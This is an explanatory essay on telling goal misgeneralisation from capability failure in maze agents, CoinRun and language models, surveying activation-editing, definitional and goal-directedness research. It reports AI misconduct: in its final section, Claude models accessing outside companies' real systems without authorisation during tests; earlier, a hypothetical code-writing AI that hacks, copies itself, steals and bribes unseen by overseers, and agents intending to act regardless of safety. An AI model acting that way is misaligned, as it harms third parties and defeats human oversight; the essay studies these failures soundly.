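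Mini and colleagues then examined the network's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. About halfway through the network, these form 128 grids of 16 × 16, called channels. In 11 of the channels, high values marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the mouse used this information, the researchers replaced the activations in those channels with activations from another maze. This changed the most probable move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place, so the channels carry mostly the cheese's position but also something else.

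Away from the forks, the channels mattered much less. Across every open square in 30 mazes, replacing them changed move probabilities by an average of 1.26% when the cheese's position was random and 0.88% when it was the same. Replacing 11 randomly chosen channels changed the probabilities by 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that these effects are somewhat weaker than one would expect if the channels encoded only the cheese's position.

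The most striking experiment changed just one of the 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues set it to a high value at a chosen point in one of the cheese channels, and the mouse often walked to the corresponding part of the maze, ignoring the real cheese. The method did not work for every destination. To measure how well it worked, they removed the cheese, made the edit for each square in turn and calculated

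P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the correct moves along the shortest path to that square. On 13 × 13 mazes, P averaged 0.647 with an edit to one channel and 0.695 with edits to all 11. Placing real cheese on the square worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

These figures are not success rates. If the mouse had a 0.647 probability of making each correct move on a ten-step path, it would complete the path without a wrong step only 1.3% of the time (0.647¹⁰). It will arrive more often than that because it can recover from wrong steps.

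The edits therefore partly changed the target, and the edited mouse could still walk through a maze to a particular place without further training. It is less certain that its movement stayed fully intact, because Mini and colleagues did not count stalls or collisions after the edits, and a low P can mean either that the mouse headed steadily somewhere else or that it hesitated. The edits also worked less well for squares far from the path between the bottom left, where the mouse always starts, and the upper right, possibly because the mouse finds routes best along the path it practised. If so, its route-finding is narrower than its walks to the corner suggest.

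They could also greatly reduce the mouse's response to cheese. For a given maze, they computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations without cheese from its activations with cheese. In a test on 100 mazes, subtracting this vector while the mouse was choosing its moves made it much less likely to turn towards the cheese. It often behaved as if the maze contained no cheese and continued towards the upper right. A vector computed in one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze.

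In the terms of the brain-injury studies, this is a single dissociation, because the mouse stopped responding to cheese but could still walk to the corner. Mini and colleagues did not try the reverse, disrupting walking while leaving the network's representation of the cheese's location intact. Their edits also worked in only one direction. Adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more. Adding a similar vector for the upper right corner drew the mouse there, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects, so the network seems to represent the two destinations at least partly separately.

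Later attempts on more complicated agents have had mixed results. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) applied similar edits to VPT, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. One edit, meant to make VPT more likely to attack, added the agent's activations for a picture of a tree and subtracted those for an empty field, both multiplied by three. This had limited success and failed when the two multipliers differed.

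A fixed edit to a policy's activations may be too crude for an agent whose situation keeps changing. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) leaves a robot team's trained policy unchanged and trains a second policy to rescale and shift some of the first policy's activations. The second policy learns by trial and error in a simulator, because the useful edit depends on the current state of the robot, its surroundings and its team.

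The clearest evidence that such edits can damage movement comes from drones. *Latent Activation Editing* (2025) reports that editing the activations of a trained navigation policy significantly improved safety in experiments that included real four-propeller drones. But the edits had to preserve the activations related to the drone's own dynamics, because otherwise the policy commanded manoeuvres the drone could not physically perform.

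## What "competent" means in a claim of competent misgeneralisation

Langosco et al. and Shah et al. define "competently" differently, so whether a mouse that walks to an empty corner has failed competently depends on the definition as well as on what the mouse did. The difference matters most for an agent that moves well but lacks some other skill the task requires.

### Pursuing a goal or following a routine

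Langosco and colleagues set two conditions. The agent must earn little reward after the shift, and its behaviour must be easier to explain as the pursuit of some goal than as a fixed routine. They call a system that pursues a goal an agent and one that follows a routine a device. Let τ be a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one run. Its probability on each explanation is

A(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R

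D(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible devices d

where η is the weight that each goal or device has before anyone sees the run. Langosco and colleagues call A the agent mixture and D the device mixture. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if its reward is low and A(τ) is greater than D(τ) on average over its runs.

They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid, where every reachable square was a possible goal. Pursuing a goal meant taking the shortest path to it, with some probability of a random move at each step, averaged over all probabilities from 0 to 1. A device saw only the kind of square directly ahead and had a fixed move for each kind, again with random errors.

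A run that heads straight for some square gets a high A. If the run takes 20 steps, with one best move out of four at each, its probability given the right goal is about 0.06. Dividing that by the roughly 400 possible goals gives an A of about 0.00016. This is high compared with the probability under random movement, since 20 random moves would produce the same run about once in a trillion tries.

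The table gives the negative logarithm of each mixture, so a lower figure means a better explanation.

| Behaviour | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal, which is where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
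| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The formula sorts the four behaviours as intended, but the test was easy. Langosco and colleagues scripted the runs rather than taking them from a trained network, and the script for capability failure made up to 50 random moves. Fifty random choices among four directions have a negative log probability of 69.3, so the device mixture explained those runs about as well as pure chance does. The test therefore separated purposeful from aimless movement. It included no routine that makes progress, such as "keep going right and jump over whatever is ahead", which fairly describes the agent in CoinRun. Whether the formula would classify the CoinRun network as an agent or a device depends on which devices the mixture includes.

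The script for goal misgeneralisation always heads for the goal's old position and never uses the real one, so it could not have reached the goal after it moved. It still meets the definition, which has no condition about whether the agent could have done what its designers intended.

Langosco and colleagues computed the mixtures only on this grid. They concede that sensible weights for the possible goals are hard to choose, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. For the video games, they considered it enough to show that some plausible unintended goal fitted the behaviour.

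### Being able to achieve the intended goal

Shah and colleagues add the condition that the system must have the capabilities necessary for the intended goal in the new setting. They define goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which the system meets this condition but its behaviour there fits some other goal instead of the intended one. If the system could not have achieved the intended goal, they call the failure a capability failure.

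The claim then depends on what "capable" means. Shah and colleagues call a system capable of a task in some setting if people can tune it to do the task well there faster than it could learn the task from scratch. Tuning might mean rewording a language model's prompt or training a network on a little more data. They call the definition provisional and hope someone will find a better one.

It works well for their simplest example, a program that books flights for a customer called Alice. The program scores each flight as

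θ₁ × cost + θ₂ × stops + θ₃ × night

and picks the highest score. Alice dislikes all three, and her choices fit the weights −1, −5 and −3. The program saw two of her past choices and learned 1, −5 and 2, which fit them equally well. Suppose it now has to choose between two non-stop flights, one by day that costs 4 and one by night that costs 7. Alice's weights give −4 and −10, but the program's give 4 and 9, so it books the expensive night flight. Tuning here means changing three numbers, so the program is capable of choosing as Alice would. It is not capable of choosing the flight with the fewest daytime legs, since that would take a feature it doesn't have.

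Neural networks have no such labelled numbers, and Shah and colleagues' examples are less exact than their definition. For an example to qualify, the system only had to visibly keep some clear capabilities, which is a weaker requirement than keeping all those needed for the intended goal. They wanted the agent among the coloured spheres to notice its penalties, stop following its partner and explore until it found the right order. Neither of the capabilities they list for it, traversal and imitation, is enough for that. They also discuss a classifier that was meant to detect malignant skin lesions but responded to the rulers in the photographs. They list its capability as "image feature detection", which a network could have without being able to detect a tumour.

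*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) again leaves out the condition. It defines an agent as robustly capable on a utility function (a score for outcomes) if its policy is optimal for that function under every distribution shift. The agent misgeneralises if it was robustly capable on the training utility in training, but in new situations is robustly capable on some other utility and does very badly on the original one. Unless the other utility is restricted, even an agent jammed against a wall meets this demanding standard, because its behaviour is optimal for a utility that rewards being jammed there. Langosco and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the possible goals and weighing them against devices, while Shah and colleagues require a non-trivial task.

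### From one skill to the whole task

A claim that an agent failed competently usually rests on an argument of this form:

1. After the shift, the agent kept skill S.
2. S is the competence that matters for the task.
3. The agent lost no other skill that the task needs.
4. So it failed because of its goal.

In CoinRun, S is running and jumping past obstacles. A recording of the agent can show that it kept S, but not whether it lost anything else. People who draw the conclusion directly from the recording assume that it didn't.

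The recording may do little to show whether the agent ignored the coin or could not recognise it. Suppose that before the test there is a 30% chance that the agent cannot recognise a coin away from the end wall, and a 50% chance that it would ignore a coin it did recognise. Suppose also that these are independent of each other and of how well it runs. The agent gets the coin only if it can recognise it and would go for it, so the chance of a miss is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5, or 65%. A miss raises the chance that the agent cannot recognise the coin from 30% to 0.3/0.65, or 46%, and the agent's good running does not lower it.

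Correlations across many agents do not establish that running and recognition survive or fail together in this agent. If they always did, the good running would reduce that 46% to zero, which is why the argument looks sound to someone who thinks of competence as one quantity.

The word "lost" is also a problem, because a mouse that always found its cheese in the corner may never have been able to recognise cheese. The third premise supports the conclusion only if it covers every skill the agent now lacks, including any it never had.

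An agent can also have both faults. In the calculation above, 23% of the misses come from agents that cannot recognise the coin and would ignore it even if they could recognise it. Such an agent has the wrong goal, but correcting the goal would not get it to the coin. Only 54% of the misses are due to the goal alone.

### Four cases

The definitions can be compared on four agents that all fail at the intended task.

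| Case | Langosco and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the coin and passes it | Goal misgeneralisation | Goal misgeneralisation, if it could also get to the coin |
| Cannot recognise coins, but heads purposefully for the end | Goal misgeneralisation | Capability failure, unless quick tuning would supply the skill |
| Has every skill but cannot combine them | Depends on what it does instead | Depends on whether "capabilities" means the separate skills or the whole task |
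| Gets stuck when the layout changes | Capability failure | Capability failure |

Both definitions were made for the case in which an agent sees the coin and passes it. Shah and colleagues give an unusually clear example of this kind with Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten examples of sums with two unknowns, in which the model had to ask for each value before answering. When they then asked for 6 + 2, Gopher asked what 6 was, and after being told that it was 6, it answered 8. Gopher could do the sum, since it did so one step after asking the unnecessary question.

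Langosco and colleagues introduce goal misgeneralisation with an agent that might not recognise a coin that has been moved. The example fits their distinction, in which capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works and goals to understanding the reward function. Knowing what a coin looks like is part of knowing what brings reward, so on this view an agent that can't recognise coins has a defective goal.

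The drawback is that every failure to perceive the target then counts as a failure of the goal. Suppose an agent goes to every coin it can make out but misses distant ones because they are only a few pixels wide. It would be odd to say it has the wrong goal when it might only need a sharper image.

Under Shah and colleagues' definition, a system has a capability if it can be tuned quickly to perform the task. An agent that already runs and jumps well would probably learn to collect coins anywhere much faster than a new network would, because it already has most of the skills it needs. It would then count as capable of collecting coins before it could recognise one, even though this missing ability resembles the flight program's missing feature and so seems to suggest the opposite answer. The answer also depends on how quick the tuning must be. If training from scratch takes 200 million steps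 and tuning takes 20 million, one person could call that quick and another could call it learning a new skill.

**Having every skill but failing to combine them.** Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, studied something close to this. They asked language models to build towers from three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The researchers first tested the skills separately, then simulated how well a model with those skills would do on the whole task if it used them fully. Their measure of goal-directedness is

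(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of skills − random result)

For example, suppose towers of two randomly chosen blocks average 15 centimetres, and the model's towers would average 17 if it made full use of its measuring skill. If its towers actually average 16, the model scores 0.5.

All the models, from 2025 or earlier, took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. Everitt and colleagues interpret this as a failure to use a skill. They acknowledge that a poor result would instead show weak planning if a model had not worked out how the steps fit together, but the models' written reasoning nearly always had the right approach.

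*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) offers a way to narrow down the causes of such failures in models that handle both images and text. It compares a model's success on a step when unaided with its success when given the correct results of the earlier steps. If the model completes the whole sequence less often than the product of its success rates on the separate steps would predict, the shortfall comes from something other than the separate skills.

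The system might be unable to combine the skills, or it might tend not to. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure can reflect a limit on what an agent can do, even when it looks like a lack of goal-directed behaviour.

Neither definition of goal misgeneralisation works well for an agent that can collect keys and open chests but never takes a key to a chest. Under Langosco and colleagues' formula, the agent will be classified as having a goal if it goes on collecting keys efficiently, and probably as a device if it wanders about, although the cause is the same in both cases. Shah and colleagues define capability for a whole task, so an agent that cannot put the parts together would not count as capable. But their condition is that the system's capabilities "include those necessary", and their table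 lists parts of tasks. Someone who checked key-collecting and chest-opening separately would wrongly conclude that the agent met the condition.

In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) trained an agent to cross a small room containing lava. The agent's policy was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that people can read. In training, the lava never moved and the goal was always in the top right corner. The agent reached the goal every time. Marton then read the tree and found that the agent had learned little more than to avoid stepping into lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which amounts to following the wall. When Marton moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck.

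Both definitions suggest that this was a capability failure, although Marton presents it as goal misgeneralisation. Marton's reading has some support, since the agent still avoided lava and its designer never wanted it to follow the wall. But Langosco and colleagues counted getting stuck as a capability failure in CoinRun, and a short list of reactions to nearby squares is almost exactly what they mean by a device. They also expect goal misgeneralisation only where training is varied enough to produce robust skills, and this agent trained in a single layout. Shah and colleagues excluded their own agent when it got stuck after they flipped its view. The rule Marton found in the tree also does not involve recognising the goal. After retraining with the goal and lava in random places, the agent could identify the goal and walk to it, so recognition was apparently one of the skills it had lacked.

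A skill profile can describe all four agents without requiring a choice of label. For Marton's agent, it would record good lava avoidance, poor route-finding in new layouts and no sign of goal recognition. People who disagree about the label could still agree on what the agent can do.

### Whether a profile can leave goals out

Most of these definitions measure competence against a goal. Langosco and colleagues look for a goal that the behaviour serves, and Friedl and colleagues define capability relative to a utility. A profile such as "navigation 2.5, vision 0.9" seems to avoid this because it includes no goal.

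But navigation always has a destination. Burden and colleagues inferred their agents' navigation levels from whether the agents fetched a reward, which assumes that fetching it was the agents' goal. An agent that walked faultlessly to the same corner every time would have missed most of the rewards, so the method would probably have given it a low navigation level. The assumption was reasonable for entrants in a competition to fetch rewards, but it is not reasonable for an agent suspected of having the wrong goal.

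Scoring navigation by where the agent does go has the opposite fault. Suppose a maze has 100 open squares, and let s(d) be how often the mouse reaches square d when it heads there. If the mouse always reaches the corner, we know that s = 1 for that one square, but its average over all 100 could be anything from 0.01 to 1. People who see it walk to the corner and say it can navigate are guessing the other 99 values from one.

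The guess may be reasonable, because a network that reaches the corner through thousands of unfamiliar mazes has presumably learned something about walls and openings that would help it reach other places. Mini and colleagues' edits often sent a mouse to other squares, which supports the guess. But the cheese had varied in position during that mouse's training, so the result may not extend to a mouse trained with only one destination.

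A defender of profiles can reply that testers can measure some skills without considering the agent's goal. Collision avoidance is the obvious example, since they can count how often an agent hits a wall. An agent with the wrong goal can get the same score as one with the right goal.

The reply is largely correct, with two qualifications. First, an agent that never moves never hits anything, so collisions have to be counted per metre travelled or per obstacle met, and routes to some destinations pass more obstacles than others. Second, the tester has to decide what counts as an obstacle. In Monster Gridworld, for instance, whether running into a monster is a mistake depends on whether the agent has a shield and on what the tester wants the agent to do.

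Skills differ in how much they depend on a target. Collision avoidance depends on it very little. Route-finding needs a destination, but a tester can use any destination and try many. Locating a target depends on which target it is, because an agent may be able to find yellow objects but not lines. A profile can include all three skills if it names the destination or target where one is needed.

A claim of competence can leave out the agent's own goal. The statement "It could reach this square if it headed there" refers to a destination but can be true of an agent that never goes there. Harding and Sharadin used this conditional to define what a model can do, and here it is applied to one skill at a time.

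In agents that plan, competence also influences goals. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that generate possible future states and then try to reach one of them. Some of these states are impossible to reach. For instance, an agent that has a sword but no shield may aim for a state remembered from an earlier attempt, when it had a shield but no sword. An observer would see it pursuing a strange goal. Zhao points out that judging whether a state is reachable takes competence, since the agent has to know what it can do and how it would get there. Better judgement reduces both goal failures and capability failures, so the two kinds of failure are hard to separate even in a planner, where one might expect the goal and the competence to sit in different components.

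### Which failures are more dangerous

Langosco and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralisation might be more dangerous than capability failure, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can reach "arbitrarily bad states", while an incapable agent can only cause accidents. Shah and colleagues similarly argue that coherent behaviour can do more harm than random behaviour because it has more impact.

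Their experiments support this only in part. In the coloured-spheres environment, an agent that followed the wrong partner scored far worse than one that stood still, but that environment has penalties that a competent agent can accumulate. In CoinRun, only the coin brings reward, so an agent that runs skilfully past it to the end wall earns the same as one that falls into the first pit.

If competence is one quantity, then the more of it survives a shift, the more a system can achieve in pursuit of a wrong goal. If competence is a profile, it matters which skills survive. For example, suppose a delivery robot is approaching a crossing where somebody is standing in the road. If m is the chance that it reaches the crossing at speed and r is the chance that it recognises the person in time to stop, the chance of an accident is m × (1 − r).

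| What happened to the robot | m | r | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept its skills, heading for the wrong address | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1% |
| Lost recognition only | 1.0 | 0.10 | 90% |
| Lost both driving and recognition | 0.1 | 0.10 | 9% |

The figures are invented, but the ranking depends little on them. The robot with the wrong goal is the safest of the three at this crossing. The most dangerous one drives well but cannot see people. Its capability failure is dangerous because it is partial, and a robot that could hardly drive would do less damage. An incompetent system does cause "only accidents", but those accidents can be very bad.

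Langosco and colleagues can answer that they meant outcomes much worse than a road accident, ones that no system would cause by blundering. Shah and colleagues describe such an outcome in a story about an AI system that writes software. Its designers want useful code, but its goal is to get people to click the "merge" button that accepts its work. It eventually hacks into other computers, runs illicit copies of itself, steals billions of dollars and bribes people to click, all without its overseers noticing in time. Shah and colleagues consider the story quite implausible as written, but they know of no technical reason why such a catastrophe couldn't happen.

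For harm of this kind the argument is stronger, because each step takes skill and a system acting at random would fail at the first. But the plan needs a particular set of skills, and a system that had all of them except the ability to hide what it was doing might be caught at the hacking stage. Writing excellent code is evidence that a system could also break into computers, since both draw on much of the same knowledge, but it is weaker evidence that the system could deceive its overseers for months. Language models' scores on text-based tests correlate strongly with one another, which is a reason not to count on such gaps, but this doesn't show that any given system has every skill the plan needs.

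The skills that make a wrong goal dangerous also need not be the ones the intended goal requires. Suppose the software-writing system could not tell a useful feature from a useless one, and no quick tuning would teach it to. It could not have done what its designers intended, so under Shah and colleagues' definition its failure would be one of capability. But it might still have every skill it needed to steal the money and pay the bribes.

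## Telling a lost skill from an unused one

A mouse that walks to an empty corner may be unable to recognise cheese, or it may recognise the cheese and go elsewhere. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot settle which explanation is right. The paper is about machines that try to learn what people want by watching them, but the argument applies to any agent.

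"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" divides an agent into a reward function R, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains both the agent's skills and its errors. A pair (p, R) fits an agent with policy π if p(R) = π. Any reward function can be part of a pair that fits, whatever the agent's policy, because one can always choose a planner that produces π from every reward function.

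Suppose a mouse comes to a fork with cheese on the left and the corner on the right, and it always turns right. At least four combinations of goal and skill could explain this behavior.

| Reward for left (cheese) | Reward for right (corner) | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Picks the action with the highest reward |
| 0 | −1 | Picks the action with the lowest reward |
| 1 | 0 | Cannot recognise cheese, and turns right by default |
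| 0 | 0 | Turns right whatever the rewards |

The top row describes a skilled mouse with the wrong goal, and the third row describes a mouse with the right goal and a missing skill. Watching the mouse in more mazes would not show which description is correct, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. One can always redescribe a lost skill as a changed goal by defining a reward of 1 for whatever move the agent makes in each situation and 0 for every other move.

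Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every pair that fits also yields the policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy itself. A planner that ignores rewards and just outputs the policy needs a program hardly longer than the policy's, so it is among the simplest explanations. Reversing the sign of the rewards and making the planner pick the lowest instead of the highest also adds almost nothing to the program's length, so the top two rows of the table are about equally simple.

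Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex than these artificial ones. This claim is a conjecture, based mostly on how complicated human biases are, and it may not hold for a mouse. But even if it is false, we still can't use simplicity to choose between an explanation and its mirror image.

### What assumptions and interventions add

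The commenter on *2-D Robustness* who described the robot that plans badly pointed out that the theorem rules out separating skill from goal only when people have no further information, and that they have further information all the time. For example, the robot's designers wrote its reward function and can see that it hasn't changed.

Armstrong and Mindermann agree that assumptions can narrow the choice. People often agree when they judge each other's aims and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. For the mouse, one could assume that an agent doesn't steer expertly towards the outcome it values least. This rules out the second row of the table but does not separate the first from the third, though evidence from inside the network can help with that. When Mini and colleagues changed a mouse's internal record of where the cheese was, the mouse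 often walked to the new place, which would be odd if it could not recognise cheese.

Even when an agent is skilled and its goal is known, its behaviour in training does not fully determine what it will do when conditions change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments. It has correctly learned that treatment A helps 40% of patients and treatment B 60%, so it recommends B. It then has to advise patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. One model of the disease that fits all the earlier data implies that A would help 20% of these patients and B 80%. Another model fits equally well but implies 80% for A and 40% for B. A system that had learned the second model would switch to A. An observer might mistake this for a new goal or a lost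 skill, when the system was only acting on a belief that its training never tested.

### Testing each skill alone

The most direct test is to check each skill separately under the shifted conditions. Measurement layouts do something similar by estimating several skills from tasks with different demands. The conditions matter because a mouse that recognises cheese in its old mazes may not recognise it in different lighting. The agent must also use the skill during the test. A mouse that always heads for the corner will fail any test of fetching cheese, even if it can recognise cheese. Language models are easier to test in this respect because the tester can ask them a question.

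Testing skills also guards against the opposite mistake of crediting a system with a good goal when it only lacks a skill. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested agents that operate computers, and separately recorded whether they showed an intention to continue regardless of safety or feasibility and whether they carried it out. The agents showed this intention in 80.8% of cases on average, but two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.2-11B, completed the undesirable actions only 21.1% and 17.7% of the time. The paper attributes these two figures to limited capability, not to better alignment.

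### Prompting and brief fine-tuning

A tester can also try to bring out a skill that the system isn't using. Prompting doesn't change the network's weights, so a model that fails a task but succeeds when told to check its work probably had most of the skill already. But prompts can also supply what was missing. A reminder to check gives the model part of a good plan, and a few worked examples can teach it a method. A model that still fails may have the skill anyway, since a different prompt might have worked.

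Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it may create the skill it was meant to reveal. Shah and colleagues' definition of capability uses fast tuning as its test, but this does not rule out the problem, because an agent that already runs and jumps has a head start whether or not it can recognise a coin. For example, such an agent might need only 2,000 levels to learn to collect a coin anywhere, while a new network might need 100,000.

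As a control, the tester could train another agent to run to the end of levels that contain no coins, then tune it in the same way. If the control also needs about 2,000 levels, the original agent's head start came from running and jumping. If the control needs 20,000, the original agent probably had some ability to recognise coins before the tuning began.

Another, less reliable method is to tune an agent on a narrow set of cases and test it on others, on the theory that a recovered skill will appear everywhere at once while a new one will stay close to the examples. Newly learned skills can spread too. Shah and colleagues' agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level and then collected it throughout the level.

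### Counting the steps of retraining

A commenter on *2-D Robustness* wanted a measure of competence that depended less on human judgement. The commenter proposed inferring an agent's reward function, then counting the steps a new system needs to match the agent's performance on it. A higher count means that the original agent was more capable.

If a mouse is jammed against a wall, the inferred reward might be for staying there, which a new system would learn to do almost immediately. If a mouse walks to the corner, the new system would have to learn to get through mazes, which takes much longer. The count therefore ranks the second mouse as more capable, which is sensible even if we accept that the jammed mouse's goal is to stay at the wall.

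Erratic behaviour is a harder case. Suppose a confused mouse makes a different series of useless moves in every maze, and the inferred reward is 1 for each move. The new system would have to learn a long, arbitrary list, which could take more steps than learning to navigate. The method would then rate the confused mouse as more competent than one that navigates well. Allowing only simple rewards, such as a reward for reaching a particular square, would avoid this, but someone would have to decide which rewards are simple enough.

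The count also depends on the learning algorithm and on how often the reward arrives. A system usually learns faster if it gets a reward for each step towards the corner than if it gets one only on arrival, though it may end up behaving the same way. The commenter suggested that the new system could instead copy the agent's behaviour directly. This would remove the need for a reward function, but it would be less clear when the copy had become as competent as the original. In both versions, the result concerns only the goal the agent actually pursues, so it doesn't show whether the mouse in the corner can recognise cheese.

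### How fully a model uses its skills

The measure of goal-directedness that Everitt and colleagues developed can help to tell an unused skill from a missing one in language models. If random choices score 10, full use of the model's skills would score 18 (the ceiling) and the model actually scores 14, its goal-directedness is

(14 − 10) / (18 − 10) = 0.5

The model has achieved half of the improvement over chance that its skills allow. If its skills were weaker and the ceiling were 14, the same result would give (14 − 10)/(14 − 10), or 1. A poor result therefore suggests an unused skill when the measure is low and a missing skill when it is close to 1.

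The block-building experiment consisted of four tasks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Skills tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks of unknown height | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them, choosing the best |
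| Plan and execute | Choose two equal towers and build them | The same three, plus building |
| Combined | Choose and build two equal towers from blocks of unknown height | All five |

The environment replaced one action in five with a random one and added an irrelevant Wikipedia passage to one update in five, both to make building harder.

Everitt and colleagues calculated the ceiling by simulation. For the task of building the tallest tower, they took the true heights of the blocks and added errors drawn at random from those the model had made when its only task was to estimate height. Suppose the blocks are 9, 8 and 7.5 centimetres high and the errors are +0.2, −0.6 and +0.3. The estimates are then 9.2, 7.4 and 7.8, so a model that made full use of its measuring skill would pick the first and third blocks and build a tower of 16.5 centimetres. The best possible two-block tower is 17 centimetres.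 They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results to get a ceiling that allows for the model's measuring errors.

The study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each model 30 times on each task and each part of a task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most goal-directed, though both seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring. These two scored very high on goal-directedness in the plan-and-execute task, which no model did perfectly, because they did about as well as their skills allowed. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a given arrangement when that was all it had to do, but did no better than the other models on the whole task. The length of the text the models had to read did not explain the drop in performance.

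The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test of whether a model would rebuild a fallen tower. Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when told to "really go for it" and shorter ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement its towers were well below the height it was capable of.

The measure depends on the separate tests revealing everything the model can do. If the model also underperforms on those tests, they underestimate its ceiling. A model that could reach 18, but whose estimated ceiling was 14, would get a perfect 1 for a score of 14. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks demand less goal-directedness than long ones, which is plausible and fits their finding that performance dropped when measuring became part of a larger task.

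They also assume that combining the skills takes no further skill. If difficulty in combining them limited the model to 15, its goal-directedness would be (14 − 10)/(15 − 10), or 0.8, instead of 0.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored high on the plan-and-execute task, which shows that they could combine several skills, so this difficulty is a less likely explanation for their shortfall elsewhere. The assumption is less secure for the other models, some of which needed a hint that their first idea for an arrangement might not be the best one.

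A model may have a skill but not use it because of another goal. Developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, which would discourage repeated measurements. A low score caused by such a goal would look the same as one caused by a lack of effort.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, partly because goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse might be seeking this particular cheese, any cheese or any food. They also describe a stone that "craves" cheese but cannot move. Its best possible behaviour is the same as random behaviour, so it would be hard to show with some measures that it isn't pursuing cheese. They concede that measuring capability first could in theory deal with such cases. In Everitt and colleagues' formula, the stone's best possible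 score equals its random score, so the result is 0/0 and the stone gets no score. The problem of detail remains, but it is milder when a tester has specified the goal in a prompt.

### The map inside a newer model

Everitt and colleagues could not test reasoning models systematically, because those models kept inventing the environment's replies. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* used a different method to study a later reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B. The model received a whole grid as text and had to navigate to a goal square. The researchers trained a small network to read the model's activations and reconstruct its internal map of the grid, labelling each square as wall, open space, agent or goal. They then checked whether moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed map.

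On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves were right on the map reconstructed from its activations. This suggests that many errors came from a faulty picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But the model's moves overall were right slightly more often on the real grid (about 87%) than on the reconstructed map (82.5%), so the map does not fully explain them. Changing activations in a single layer also did not change the model's moves, and the researchers have not shown that the model uses the information they decoded.

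A simpler test in the same study needed no access to the network. When the model had to fetch a key to open a door, it reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. It reached the goal in 98.9% of these runs, so it had not lost the ability to navigate but seems to have been distracted by the key.

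### Models that discounted signs of reality

In a more serious case in 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. They worked effectively for hours, so their technical skills were intact. In July, Anthropic explained that the models had treated the real systems as part of the exercise, which sounds like a failure to judge the situation. In September, after a fuller investigation, Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned. It identified biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to complete the task. It also said it should not have made strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they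 said.

To test whether Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, could recognise a real system, the investigators showed separate copies of it each piece of evidence without the surrounding history. The copies judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said the evidence came from a real system in only about 1% of its steps. It had called the evidence simulated in 72% of them and had not addressed the question in the rest.

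This looks like an unused skill, but the comparison is not quite even because only the copies, not the original model, were asked a direct question. A model that calls nearly everything real would also score well, so the 79% would be more informative if we also knew how the same copies judged evidence from a genuine simulation.

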